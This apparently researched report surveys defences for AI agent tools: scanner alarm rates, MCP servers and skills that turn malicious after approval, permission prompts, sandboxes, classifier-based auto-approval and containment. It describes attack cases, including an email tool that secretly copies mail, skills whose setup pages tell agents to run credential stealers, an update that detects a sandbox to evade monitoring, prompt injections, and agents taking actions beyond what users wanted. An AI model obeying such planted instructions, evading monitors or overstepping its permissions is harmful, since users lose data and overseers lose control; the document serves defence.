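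The other 99.48% may not all have been false alarms. In the 15 cases, the skill matched a repository that itself seemed suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project might not have counted. The study also left out ClawHub skills, which had no GitHub repository to examine. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

To check the method, two researchers independently examined 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them harmless. That sample is too small to rule out a serious problem. If 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain no malicious ones about one time in twenty.

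The context check costs about one cent per skill, so a company could run it on every flagged skill that has a repository. It would help reviewers understand alarms and decide which skills to examine first, but reviewers shouldn't use it to clear a skill that could do serious damage.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills and 100 of them, or 1%, are malicious. A scanner that detects 97% of the malicious skills catches 97. If it also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless skills, it raises 198 false alarms. Only 97 of the 295 alarms, or about one in three, are real.

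In general, if p is the malicious share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table repeats the calculation for a malicious share of 12%, roughly what Koi found on ClawHub in February 2026, and for the 87% detection rate on real skills. The false-alarm rate is 2% throughout.

| Malicious share | Detection rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Passed skills that are malicious |
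|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 97 | 3 | 198 | 33% | 1 in 3,235 |
| 1% | 87% | 87 | 13 | 198 | 31% | 1 in 747 |
| 12% | 97% | 1,164 | 36 | 176 | 87% | 1 in 241 |
| 12% | 87% | 1,044 | 156 | 176 | 86% | 1 in 56 |

If 12% of skills are malicious, most alarms are real, so a reviewer can treat each one as a probable attack. But a skill that passes is also much more likely to be malicious than it would be if the share were 1%. A company rarely knows what share of the tools its developers request is malicious, though it is probably lower for established vendors than for new accounts on an open marketplace.

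When malicious skills are rare, the false-alarm rate strongly affects the share of alarms that are real. Three false alarms in 150 samples are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. At 6%, a set of 10,000 skills of which 1% are malicious would produce 594 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven would be real. With Sentry's measured rates, about one alarm in 25 would be real.

If a person needs 15 to 30 minutes to review each alarm, as expert labelling did for Liu, Wang and colleagues, the 295 alarms in the first example would take 74 to 148 hours. Reviewers who find that two in three are false may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

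### What a passed scan entitles an operator to claim

After a clean rule-based scan, an operator can claim that a named scanner, with stated rules and settings, found no match in a given version of the skill on a given date. After monitored execution, it can claim that the skill broke none of the stated policies during the test. Neither result justifies a label such as "safe". An operator that publishes a detection rate should also publish the false-alarm rate and describe the test set.

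A person should examine the tool, even if every scan is clean, in any of these cases:

- The tool needs full review because of the damage it could do.
- Its instructions tell the agent to install software, change its own settings or hide something from the user.
- The company can't inspect important parts of the code, or the test run didn't reach the tool's main functions.

A person should also review a tool when a scanner flags it but the company still wants to use it, or when scanners disagree about a serious risk.

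A company can't rely on a scanner to refer the cases it gets wrong to a human. The system that Truong-Le and colleagues built refers a skill to a human analyst if it can't reach a verdict after three rounds of analysis. In their test, it missed 12 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five harmless ones, but it referred no skills to an analyst. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the tools that pass, which may be their only way to find out what the scanner misses.

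## Keeping an approval valid when the tool changes

Suppose a company reviews and approves the tracker's MCP server on Monday, and the publisher updates it on Thursday. Whether the agent may use the update depends on what the company approved.

### Approving a name or approving its contents

If the company approved the server's name, agents can use whatever the publisher supplies under that name. If it approved an exact set of files, Thursday's version needs a new decision. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), MCP users consent to a tool's name and not to its definition, so a server can keep the name and change everything else. Phones are stricter and prompt the user again when an app update declares new capabilities.

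A tool's description, its code and the outside content it fetches can all change after approval. The model reads the description, so new wording can give the agent new instructions. The model doesn't see the code, which can change while the name, description and parameters stay the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes two less obvious ways to change what runs: a malicious update to a package the server depends on, and a remote address that is redirected to an attacker's machine. Outside content is the hardest to track. If a skill directs the agent to follow instructions on a web page, whoever controls the page can change those instructions without changing the skill.

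*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. Between versions, 51.1% changed their description, packages or address, and 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes must be innocent, such as clearer wording or a new hosting company. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so its records can't show whether the text the model reads has changed.

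Harnesses don't fill this gap either. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found no evidence that any of them asks for a new approval when a tool starts to accept more inputs. They couldn't determine how two of the eight behave.

### Three tools that changed after people installed them

In September 2025, a developer published `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It let agents send email through Postmark. Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as expected and that version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to the developer's address. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm.

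The postmark-mcp package seems to have been harmless for only about two days. The Hacker News (2025) dates its upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi uses the case to warn about tools that stay harmless for months before they turn malicious, which doesn't fit these dates. The package was downloaded 1,643 times, and Koi's figure of about 300 affected organisations is a guess based on weekly downloads. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove it from machines where it was already installed.

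The security company AIR altered a test skill's behavior by changing only a web page. The skill claimed to build landing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and told the agent to follow setup instructions on a site that AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the skill's link first led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is more credible than the number because the scanners examine only the submitted files.

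Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the third case, in which an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on the marketplace Skills.sh on 5 July 2026, still identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files looked ordinary and directed the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting.

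The marketplace and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By then the counters showed more than 1.7 million installs, though this total doesn't count unique users and includes installs from before the skills turned malicious. Zenity sells security for agents, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out, but its account gives dates and code changes that others can check.

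A company that had recorded a hash of the approved files would have noticed the changes to `postmark-mcp` and to the Paperclip skills. The hash would not have helped with AIR's skill, because none of its files changed.

### Permissions that outlast the code

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the underlying weakness the "tool update gap" in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They tested seven harnesses: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In each one, they installed a harmless tool and then replaced its code with a harmful version that had the same name, description and parameters. All seven ran the new code with the old code's permissions. Some asked the user to confirm individual calls, but not to approve the new code. The harmful updates nearly always succeeded while the tool kept doing its normal job.

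The main test tool tidied up text. One harmful update made it also send out a file of credentials, another made it place an order through a web service, and a third made it overwrite a research note. The researchers wrote all the code themselves and used invented data, so the study shows what an attacker could do, not how often this happens. They then tried three defences on the same updates.

### A gate that accepts similar files

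A company could let small updates through automatically and send large ones to a reviewer. An ordinary hash can't support this rule, because any edit changes it completely. Kan and colleagues used TLSH, which gives similar files similar hashes. The gate accepts an update if the distance d between its TLSH hash and the approved file's is less than a threshold t, which the company picks, and rejects it otherwise.

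The researchers tried the gate on 40 legitimate updates and the three harmful ones. Half of the legitimate updates were small edits and half added features, such as text statistics or a new report format. The distances were:

- 1 to 221 for the legitimate updates, with all 20 new features between 173 and 221
- 145 for the harmful update that places an order
- 156 for the one that sends out credentials
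- 233 for the one that overwrites a note

The company has to set t at 145 or lower to block all three harmful updates. At 145, the gate also rejects every new feature and two of the small edits, for a total of 22 of the 40 legitimate updates (55%). The company has to set t above 221 to accept all 40 legitimate updates. At 233, the gate blocks only the update that overwrites a note.

| Threshold t | Harmful updates blocked | Legitimate updates rejected |
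|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40, including all 20 new features |
| 173 | 1 of 3 | 20 to 22 of 40, including all 20 new features |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | None |

A middle threshold is worse than either extreme. At 173, the company still loses every new feature but stops only one attack. Any threshold high enough to admit a new feature also admits the updates at 145 and 156.

These exact numbers depend on the test file, which was only 808 bytes, so any new feature changed much of it. On larger files the gate rejects fewer legitimate updates. At a threshold of 145, it would have blocked one of 18 past updates to files in Amazon's and GitHub's MCP servers. But a harmful change is also harder to notice in a larger file. In tests, a harmful change to a file in GitHub's server had a distance of 3. Another, to a different server's file, had a distance of 9, while an ordinary maintenance update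 to that file measured 22. Similarity is a poor reason to skip a review, since a single line was enough to steal email through `postmark-mcp`.

### Reading or running each update

Kan and colleagues next used Cisco's MCP Scanner to have a language model review each update's code. When the code was readable, the model rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates and accepted all 100 legitimate ones. The researchers then scrambled the code with PyArmor, which makes Python code hard to read but keeps it working. The model rejected only 6.7% of the scrambled harmful updates. It also rejected seven of the 100 scrambled legitimate updates and reached no verdict on two.

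Some publishers scramble their code to protect it from copying, so scrambling doesn't prove bad intent. NVIDIA's SkillSpector rejected every scrambled package, including 20 legitimate ones, but accepted all three harmful packages when their code was readable. A company could refuse unreadable updates and have a model review the rest, though the study didn't test this combination. This would exclude some honest publishers, but a company can reasonably refuse a scrambled update when the approved version was readable.

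The model also needs to see all the code. When shown only 2,000 characters of each file, it approved all 15 readable harmful versions. With the full files, it rejected 14 and reached no verdict on the other. A company that shortens long files to save money could lose most of the benefit of the review.

The last defence, a system adapted from SkillDetonate, ran each update in a sandbox and monitored it. It raised an alert in all 30 runs of harmful updates, scrambled or not, and in none of the 30 runs of harmless tools. But the researchers wrote another update that checked how its environment identified users and did nothing harmful if it seemed to be in the sandbox. This update passed all ten monitored runs and caused harm in all ten ordinary runs. The check relied on a detail of this sandbox, and a better sandbox might defeat it, but an attacker could look for another difference between the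 sandbox and ordinary use.

A review by the model took 18.0 seconds and cost $0.00461, while a monitored run took 112.8 seconds and cost $0.00697. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests and the prices are estimates from published rates. Kan and colleagues conclude that broad monitoring would be costly for repeated checks, but that seems too pessimistic for a company with a modest catalogue. A company with 100 tools, each updated twice a month, would need 2,400 checks a year. Model review would take 12 hours of computer time and cost about $11, and monitored runs would take 75 hours and cost about $17. Staff time would cost far more. If the checks wrongly rejected 5% of those updates, reviewers would have to investigate 120 false alarms a year.

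### What a pin, a hash and a signature cover

Kan and colleagues argue that an approval should cover only the exact code that someone reviewed, so any change to the code cancels it. Companies usually do this by pinning, which works only if they pin enough.

The hash in the catalogue entry has to cover the packages a tool depends on as well as the tool's own files. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers at different times and compared the answers. Four servers needed reinstalling between two rounds, and three tools then behaved differently, although no server's version had changed. The likely cause is that reinstalling a server can fetch newer versions of the packages it depends on. A company can prevent this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. It should also store the approved copy itself, so that it can reinstall the tool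 without downloading it again from the publisher.

A company can't hash a remote server, but it can compare the server's tool definitions with the approved ones whenever the agent connects. It can also repeat a few test calls, though these cause false alarms for tools whose results are supposed to change, such as a weather service.

A digital signature establishes who released an update. The publisher signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can check that the signature matches and that nobody altered the files afterwards. A related record, called provenance, links a package to the source code and the automated process that produced it. Kan and colleagues note that a malicious publisher can still release a malicious update that passes all of these checks. The attacker behind the Paperclip clone did something close to this. The attacker released one package on PyPI, the public library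 of Python packages, through an automated process tied to a public repository. The repository's code was harmless, but the process published different files that the attacker had uploaded by hand.

### Four rules for reviewing updates

| Rule | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the tool and review every update | Reviewers' time, and later fixes | Harm the reviewer overlooks |
| Review again only when the description or permissions change | Fewer reviews, many of them about harmless changes | New code behind the same definition |
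| Wait a fixed period before adopting an update | Days or weeks without new features and fixes | Attacks that nobody discovers in time |
| Accept signed updates from trusted publishers | Deciding whom to trust and checking their keys | A dishonest publisher or a stolen account |

All four also miss changes to outside content unless the company deals with that separately.

Reviewing every update is the strictest rule, and the work it takes depends on how often publishers release them. Ameur and colleagues counted 1,856 releases of 45 server packages between January 2025 and September 2026, an average of about two a month for each package. A company with ten such servers would have about 20 updates a month to review. Reviewing each server once a month and skipping the versions in between would halve that. Reviewers can also save time by reading only what changed since the approved version,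 which in the case of `postmark-mcp` was one line.

The company can save more time by reviewing a tool again only when its definition changes, as Microsoft does when a server's metadata changes. The number of reviews then depends on what counts as a change. Ameur and colleagues worked out how often different rules would have asked for a new approval across 565 pairs of successive releases:

| Ask again when | New approvals |
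|---|---|
| The description or the inputs change | 2,004 |
| The inputs change | 1,197 |
| The tool may accept something that it didn't accept before | 645 |
| Calls that used to work would now fail | 617 |

Software developers often use the last of these rules to judge whether an update is safe to adopt, but an update can pass it and still invalidate an earlier approval. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands, added an optional `shell` input that lets the agent choose which program interprets a command. Every old call still worked, but a company that had restricted the commands with one interpreter in mind could no longer be sure what the agent might run. The rule would have allowed this change and 411 others that widened what a tool accepts.

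The third rule, proposed by Ameur and colleagues, catches these changes and requires only 28 more approvals. It also lets through updates that only narrow what a tool accepts. Many of its approval requests would still be for harmless additions, such as a limit on the number of results. The researchers judged that at least 76 of the 412 widening changes affected what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. Most of the changes they flagged came from two packages, so the rate could be very different in another company's catalogue.

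Rules based on definitions miss any change made only to the code. They would have missed the extra line in `postmark-mcp` and all the harmful updates that Kan and colleagues wrote. They also miss new instructions in a skill's files unless the company treats the whole text as part of the description. Dropping the description from the check would save 807 approvals in the table, but it is risky because the model acts on that text. A language model could sort the changes in wording and pass on only those that give the agent new instructions.

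### How long to wait

Like a slow approval, a fixed waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious version first. Several package managers, including npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv, added a setting for this in 2025 and 2026, as did Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the explicit purpose was to stop malicious packages from spreading quickly.

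The Paperclip attacker published malicious packages on PyPI and malicious skills on Skills.sh, which gives some evidence of how long the wait should be. People found one PyPI package in under two hours and the other within an hour, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious. Zenity (2026) mentions another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and reached more than 250,000 installs. A two-week wait would probably have been enough for `postmark-mcp`, because the malicious version came out on 17 September and the press reported it before the end of the month.

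How long to wait therefore depends on how closely people watch the place the tool comes from. A few days may be enough for a popular package on PyPI or npm. In the Paperclip case, even three weeks would not have been enough for a skill from an open marketplace, so the company should review updates to such skills instead of relying on a wait. Waiting is impossible with a remote server unless the publisher keeps the old version running.

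### When to trust the publisher

Accepting signed updates takes reviewers the least time and stops some impersonators. A company that accepted email tools only from Postmark would have rejected `postmark-mcp`. A list of approved publishers would also have excluded the Paperclip clone, which came from the account `getpaperclipai` rather than the real `paperclipai`.

The rule doesn't protect against a publisher on the list. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. They also cite `event-stream`, a popular npm package that an attacker took over and used to steal cryptocurrency. A company might accept signed updates to a documentation search tool from a vendor it already depends on, since that vendor could harm it in other ways. It shouldn't do the same for an email tool from someone it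 knows only by an account name.

### Delayed security fixes

The main objection to pinning is that an old version keeps its old flaws. When a publisher fixes a weakness, companies that pinned the earlier version stay exposed until they approve the new one, and attackers can read about the weakness in the meantime. This is a serious concern because Kraishan estimates, after correcting for the scanner's errors, that about 7.6% of the servers examined have a high-severity weakness, most often accepting network connections without a login. These are mostly ordinary mistakes, and a company may well be more likely to suffer from one of them than from a publisher that turns malicious.

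One reply is that the delay comes mostly from people not knowing about an update or not acting on it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined software projects that use packages from Maven, Java's main package repository. The median delay in adopting a security fix was 10.4 days where Dependabot proposed every new version, and 73.2 days where it proposed only updates that fixed a published vulnerability. The projects that asked for every update may have been more careful, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests a company can keep its tools pinned and still adopt fixes in under two weeks if software proposes each update and someone is responsible for deciding on it.

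The company can also let security fixes skip the waiting period and go to the front of the review queue, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed. Fixes still need review, because an attacker can call any release a security fix. A notice from an independent source, such as a public vulnerability database, is better evidence that the fix is real. If the reviewer can't decide quickly, the company can turn off the affected function until they do.

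These replies don't help a company that pins its tools and then forgets to update them. Someone has to be responsible for each catalogue entry, and an update that has waited more than, say, 30 days should go to that person's manager. A company that can't find anyone to do this would probably be safer with automatic updates from well-known publishers, at least for tools that can't do much damage.

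### Outside content and a rule for each level

The company can extend the pin to some outside content. If a skill tells the agent to follow a setup page, the reviewer can save a copy of the page in the skill's folder and point the instruction to the copy, so that the hash covers it. If the page tells the agent to download a program, the company can store that program too. AIR's trick would have failed against a copy made at the time of review, because the agent would have kept reading the genuine Stitch documentation.

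This doesn't work for tools meant to fetch current information, such as news or new tickets. The reviewer has to treat that information as untrusted when classifying the tool, and rely on limits on what the agent can do after reading it.

Each of the three levels of review can have its own rule for updates. At the light level, the company can adopt updates automatically after a week or two if the tool's definition hasn't changed and the automated checks find nothing. At the standard level, it can pin the tool, have a model read every change, and call in a person when the tool accepts new inputs or its instructions change. At the full level, a person should read every change to the code before agents can use it. If the code is on the publisher's servers, nobody at the company can do that, so the company should decide which credentials to give the tool on the assumption that the publisher can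 change the code without notice.

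## Prompts, permission limits and withdrawal once a tool is in use

If nobody at the company can read a tool's code, the company has to rely on controls that apply while agents use the tool. The harness can prompt the user for approval before each action, the company can limit what the tool can access, and someone can withdraw the tool if it misbehaves. If these controls work well enough, reviewers could spend less time on each tool before admitting it.

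Most agent products already give users some control over what the agent does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules for the agent.

### What an approval prompt shows

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to email a financial report. A typical prompt names the tool, `send_email_with_attachment`, and offers "Allow" and "Always Allow". A user who picks "Always Allow" also authorises every later email, whatever the attachment and whoever the recipient. Similarly, a user who lets `fs.search` look for prices in the sales folder also lets it search the whole home directory.

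A user's approval of a call is no evidence that the code behind it is safe, even if the user reads the prompt carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program. If one of the program's dependencies is malicious, the build can read the user's SSH key and change the command line's settings, but the prompt shows only the build command.

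### How people respond to prompts

Long sessions can produce many permission prompts. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports an analysis of 52 real coding sessions, which averaged 540 tool calls each. Even with a list that automatically approved common commands and edits inside the project, 28.5% of the calls would have triggered a prompt, or about 154 per session.

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, a much larger share than for permission prompts.

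Anthropic tested users' attention more directly with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing prompts with its own automated system.

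Li, Khabra and colleagues had a similar stake in the results, because they had built ConLeash, a replacement for ordinary prompts. In their study, 16 people used both. Thirteen used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and three read the prompts carefully. The sample is too small to establish how common either habit is.

Developers who carefully check the code an agent writes don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings to make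 people read prompts.

Prompts also leave out things users need to know. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood what they could observe, such as outputs and code changes, but were less sure how agents used data or what they did in the background. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent and where it was running. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. The findings are self-reported. Still, a user who can't see how a tool handles data is unlikely to notice a dishonest tool, even if they read every prompt carefully.

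Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, 205 of them from GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review played a part in 105 reports, the model in 168 and the harness in 218, and many reports had more than one cause. People rarely report a prompt that worked, so the study can't measure how often prompts prevent harm. But the high figure for harnesses suggests a company would gain more from better limits than from reminding users to pay attention.

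### Sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Within those limits, the agent can run largely without asking for permission. Anthropic presented the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* in October 2025. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions it stopped.

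A sandbox can block legitimate work and still allow harm. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Agents could still delete project files or leak any credentials available inside the sandbox. Of the six major harnesses the researchers compared, three left the sandbox off by default, two had it on but could fall back to running commands outside it, and one had none.

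A sandbox around the agent may also leave the tool outside. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Anthropic first ran local MCP servers there too, but moved them out because they were hard to audit, updates to the virtual machine broke them, and some needed to reach other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. A reviewer who relies on a sandbox should therefore check that the tool's own program runs inside it.

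### Approval by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. A company that expects its developers to see permission prompts should check their settings.

Some actions skip the classifier, including file reads, edits inside the project and commands covered by a narrow rule the user has set. The rest, including calls to outside tools, go through a quick check that flags anything suspicious and a slower one that reasons about what was flagged. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's calls but withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs, so that neither can influence it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks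 for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier can open files before deciding, so it can read a script the agent is trying to run.

| Developer | What it measured | Result |
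|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 tool calls by its employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Cursor | Ordinary use of Auto-review | Blocked about 4% of reviewed actions; interrupted the user in about 7% of chats |

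The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions, along with invented dangerous cases. Its figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but they don't establish that it is safe, because Cursor hasn't published a miss rate.

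In the study of testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Both missed the remaining 110, about one in ten. Adding a human prompt for every action on top of auto mode would therefore have helped very little in that test.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, also made 720 prompt injection attempts for Anthropic, and none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models with permission checks switched off, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

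None of these results covers a tool whose own code is malicious. When auto mode launched, Willison pointed out that it let agents install the Python packages a project lists. If the list doesn't pin exact versions, a compromised package can get in. He also distrusts model-based protections because they can give different answers to the same request, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

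### Permissions limited to a task

ConLeash instead ties each permission to what a call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and whether the call changes anything. If a user allows searches of the sales folder, for instance, the agent can repeat them without asking, but a search of the home directory triggers a new prompt. The user can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as a ban on sending outsiders files from outside the project.

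In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary (95.5%). Li, Khabra and colleagues exclude malicious MCP servers from the threats they consider, so people using ConLeash still need to check who wrote a server and what its code does.

A company can test which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) proposes having an agent do the same coding task with the same instructions, first with all the requested permissions and then with one removed. If the result still passes the project's tests, even if the agent was refused something and found another way, the task probably didn't need that permission. This method finds excess access only for the tasks someone tries, and a permission that a task does need may still be dangerous.

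*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether users are better protected when they write the rules themselves. In August 2026, 113 people with no professional software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on a model, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

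The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that was asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they often said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133.

By these numbers, the group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions and the group without them about 60%. Both rates are much higher than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones. The studies differ in other ways too, but prompts probably work better when they are few and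 easy to understand.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that reserves permission prompts for certain actions. Agents can edit files in the user's work folders without asking. They must always ask before submitting a computing job and before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because a change there could loosen their own permissions.

### The argument for containment before detection

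The security company CertiK argues that agent platforms rely too much on detecting bad skills. In *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, it calls for a sandbox by default and for permissions that each skill declares and the software enforces. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some dangerous skills will pass any review.
2. A skill that passes can use whatever the agent can reach, unless something restricts it.
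3. Software can enforce restrictions without recognising that a skill is dangerous.
4. The restrictions can be tight enough to prevent serious harm and loose enough for the skill to work.
5. People will leave the restrictions switched on.
6. A platform should therefore depend on containment for its security and use detection only to filter out obvious abuse.

There is good evidence that dangerous skills get past review. CertiK, for example, uploaded a search skill with a deliberate flaw to ClawHub. OpenClaw's own review marked it as suspicious, but VirusTotal hadn't finished its scan, and the skill installed without a meaningful warning. CertiK then used the flaw to run a program on the host computer. OpenClaw's sandbox could have limited the damage, but using it was optional.

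Fixed restrictions can also stop attacks that leave a classifier nothing to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps along with instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions looked legitimate because they came from the user, but a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outgoing request would have stopped the attack.

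The assumption that people will leave restrictions on is weaker. CertiK concedes that users often turn off a sandbox that is hard to use or breaks common skills, so a company that wants to rely on containment has to put resources into making it work with the tools people need. CertiK compares agent platforms with Apple, which doesn't depend on App Store review alone. Apple does still review apps, so the comparison supports using both review and containment. CertiK also sells a skill scanner, which makes its doubts about scanning somewhat more credible.

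### An email tool that never exceeds its permissions

Restrictions cannot be made tight enough for some tools, such as `postmark-mcp`. When a user asks the agent to send a brochure to a customer, the agent calls the tool with the customer's address. The tool's code then adds the developer as a hidden recipient and passes the message to Postmark's service.

The prompt shows only the customer's address. The sandbox has to allow connections to Postmark for the tool to send anything. Auto mode's classifier would be checking a call that matches the user's request, and ConLeash would be checking an approved recipient.

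Something similar happened in Claude Cowork. A malicious file in a user's folder contained instructions for Claude to upload other files to Anthropic's own service, using an attacker's key. The network filter allowed that address because Cowork needs it, so the files went to the attacker's account even though, according to Anthropic, the sandbox worked perfectly. Anthropic fixed this by making the filter also check the key and reject any that didn't belong to the session.

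A company could do the equivalent for email by sending all mail through its own server, which would refuse any recipient not on an approved list. That works for a tool that writes to colleagues or a few suppliers, but not for one that has to write to new customers. It also fails if the tool runs on the publisher's servers, because the publisher receives each message before the company's mail server can check it.

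The controls do better when the tool is honest and an outsider misleads the agent:

| Control | A malicious email tells the agent to forward the inbox | The tool's code adds a hidden recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Shows the strange recipient, if the user reads it | Shows only the recipient the agent chose |
| Sandbox that allows the mail service | Lets the message out | Lets the message out |
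| Approval by a model | May block a call that the user didn't request | Sees a call that the user did request |
| Permission limited to certain recipients | Blocks the call | Checks only the recipient in the call |
| Recipient list on the company's mail server | Blocks the message | Blocks the copy, if all mail goes through the server |
| Reading the code before admission | Doesn't help | Can reveal the extra line |

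Containment can therefore replace much of the review for a tool that would have to exceed its permissions to do serious harm. If the labelling skill runs in a container that can reach only the tracker, with an account that can only read issues and change labels, a malicious version could do little more than mislabel bugs. But if a tool can do serious harm with the access its job requires, someone still has to examine the publisher, the code and each update, or the company must allow only a weaker version.

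### How to withdraw a tool

When a tool turns out to be dangerous, the company has to find every installation, disable the tool, revoke its credentials and work out what it did.

The catalogue lists the tools the company approved but not where people installed them, so the company also needs an inventory of each installation's exact version, machine or account, credentials and user. Software can collect this from harness settings, project files such as `.mcp.json`, plugin lists, skill folders and servers that run agents unattended. A search for a tool should use both its name and its file hashes, because someone may have renamed or edited a copy. Laptops that are switched off during a scan will need another one later.

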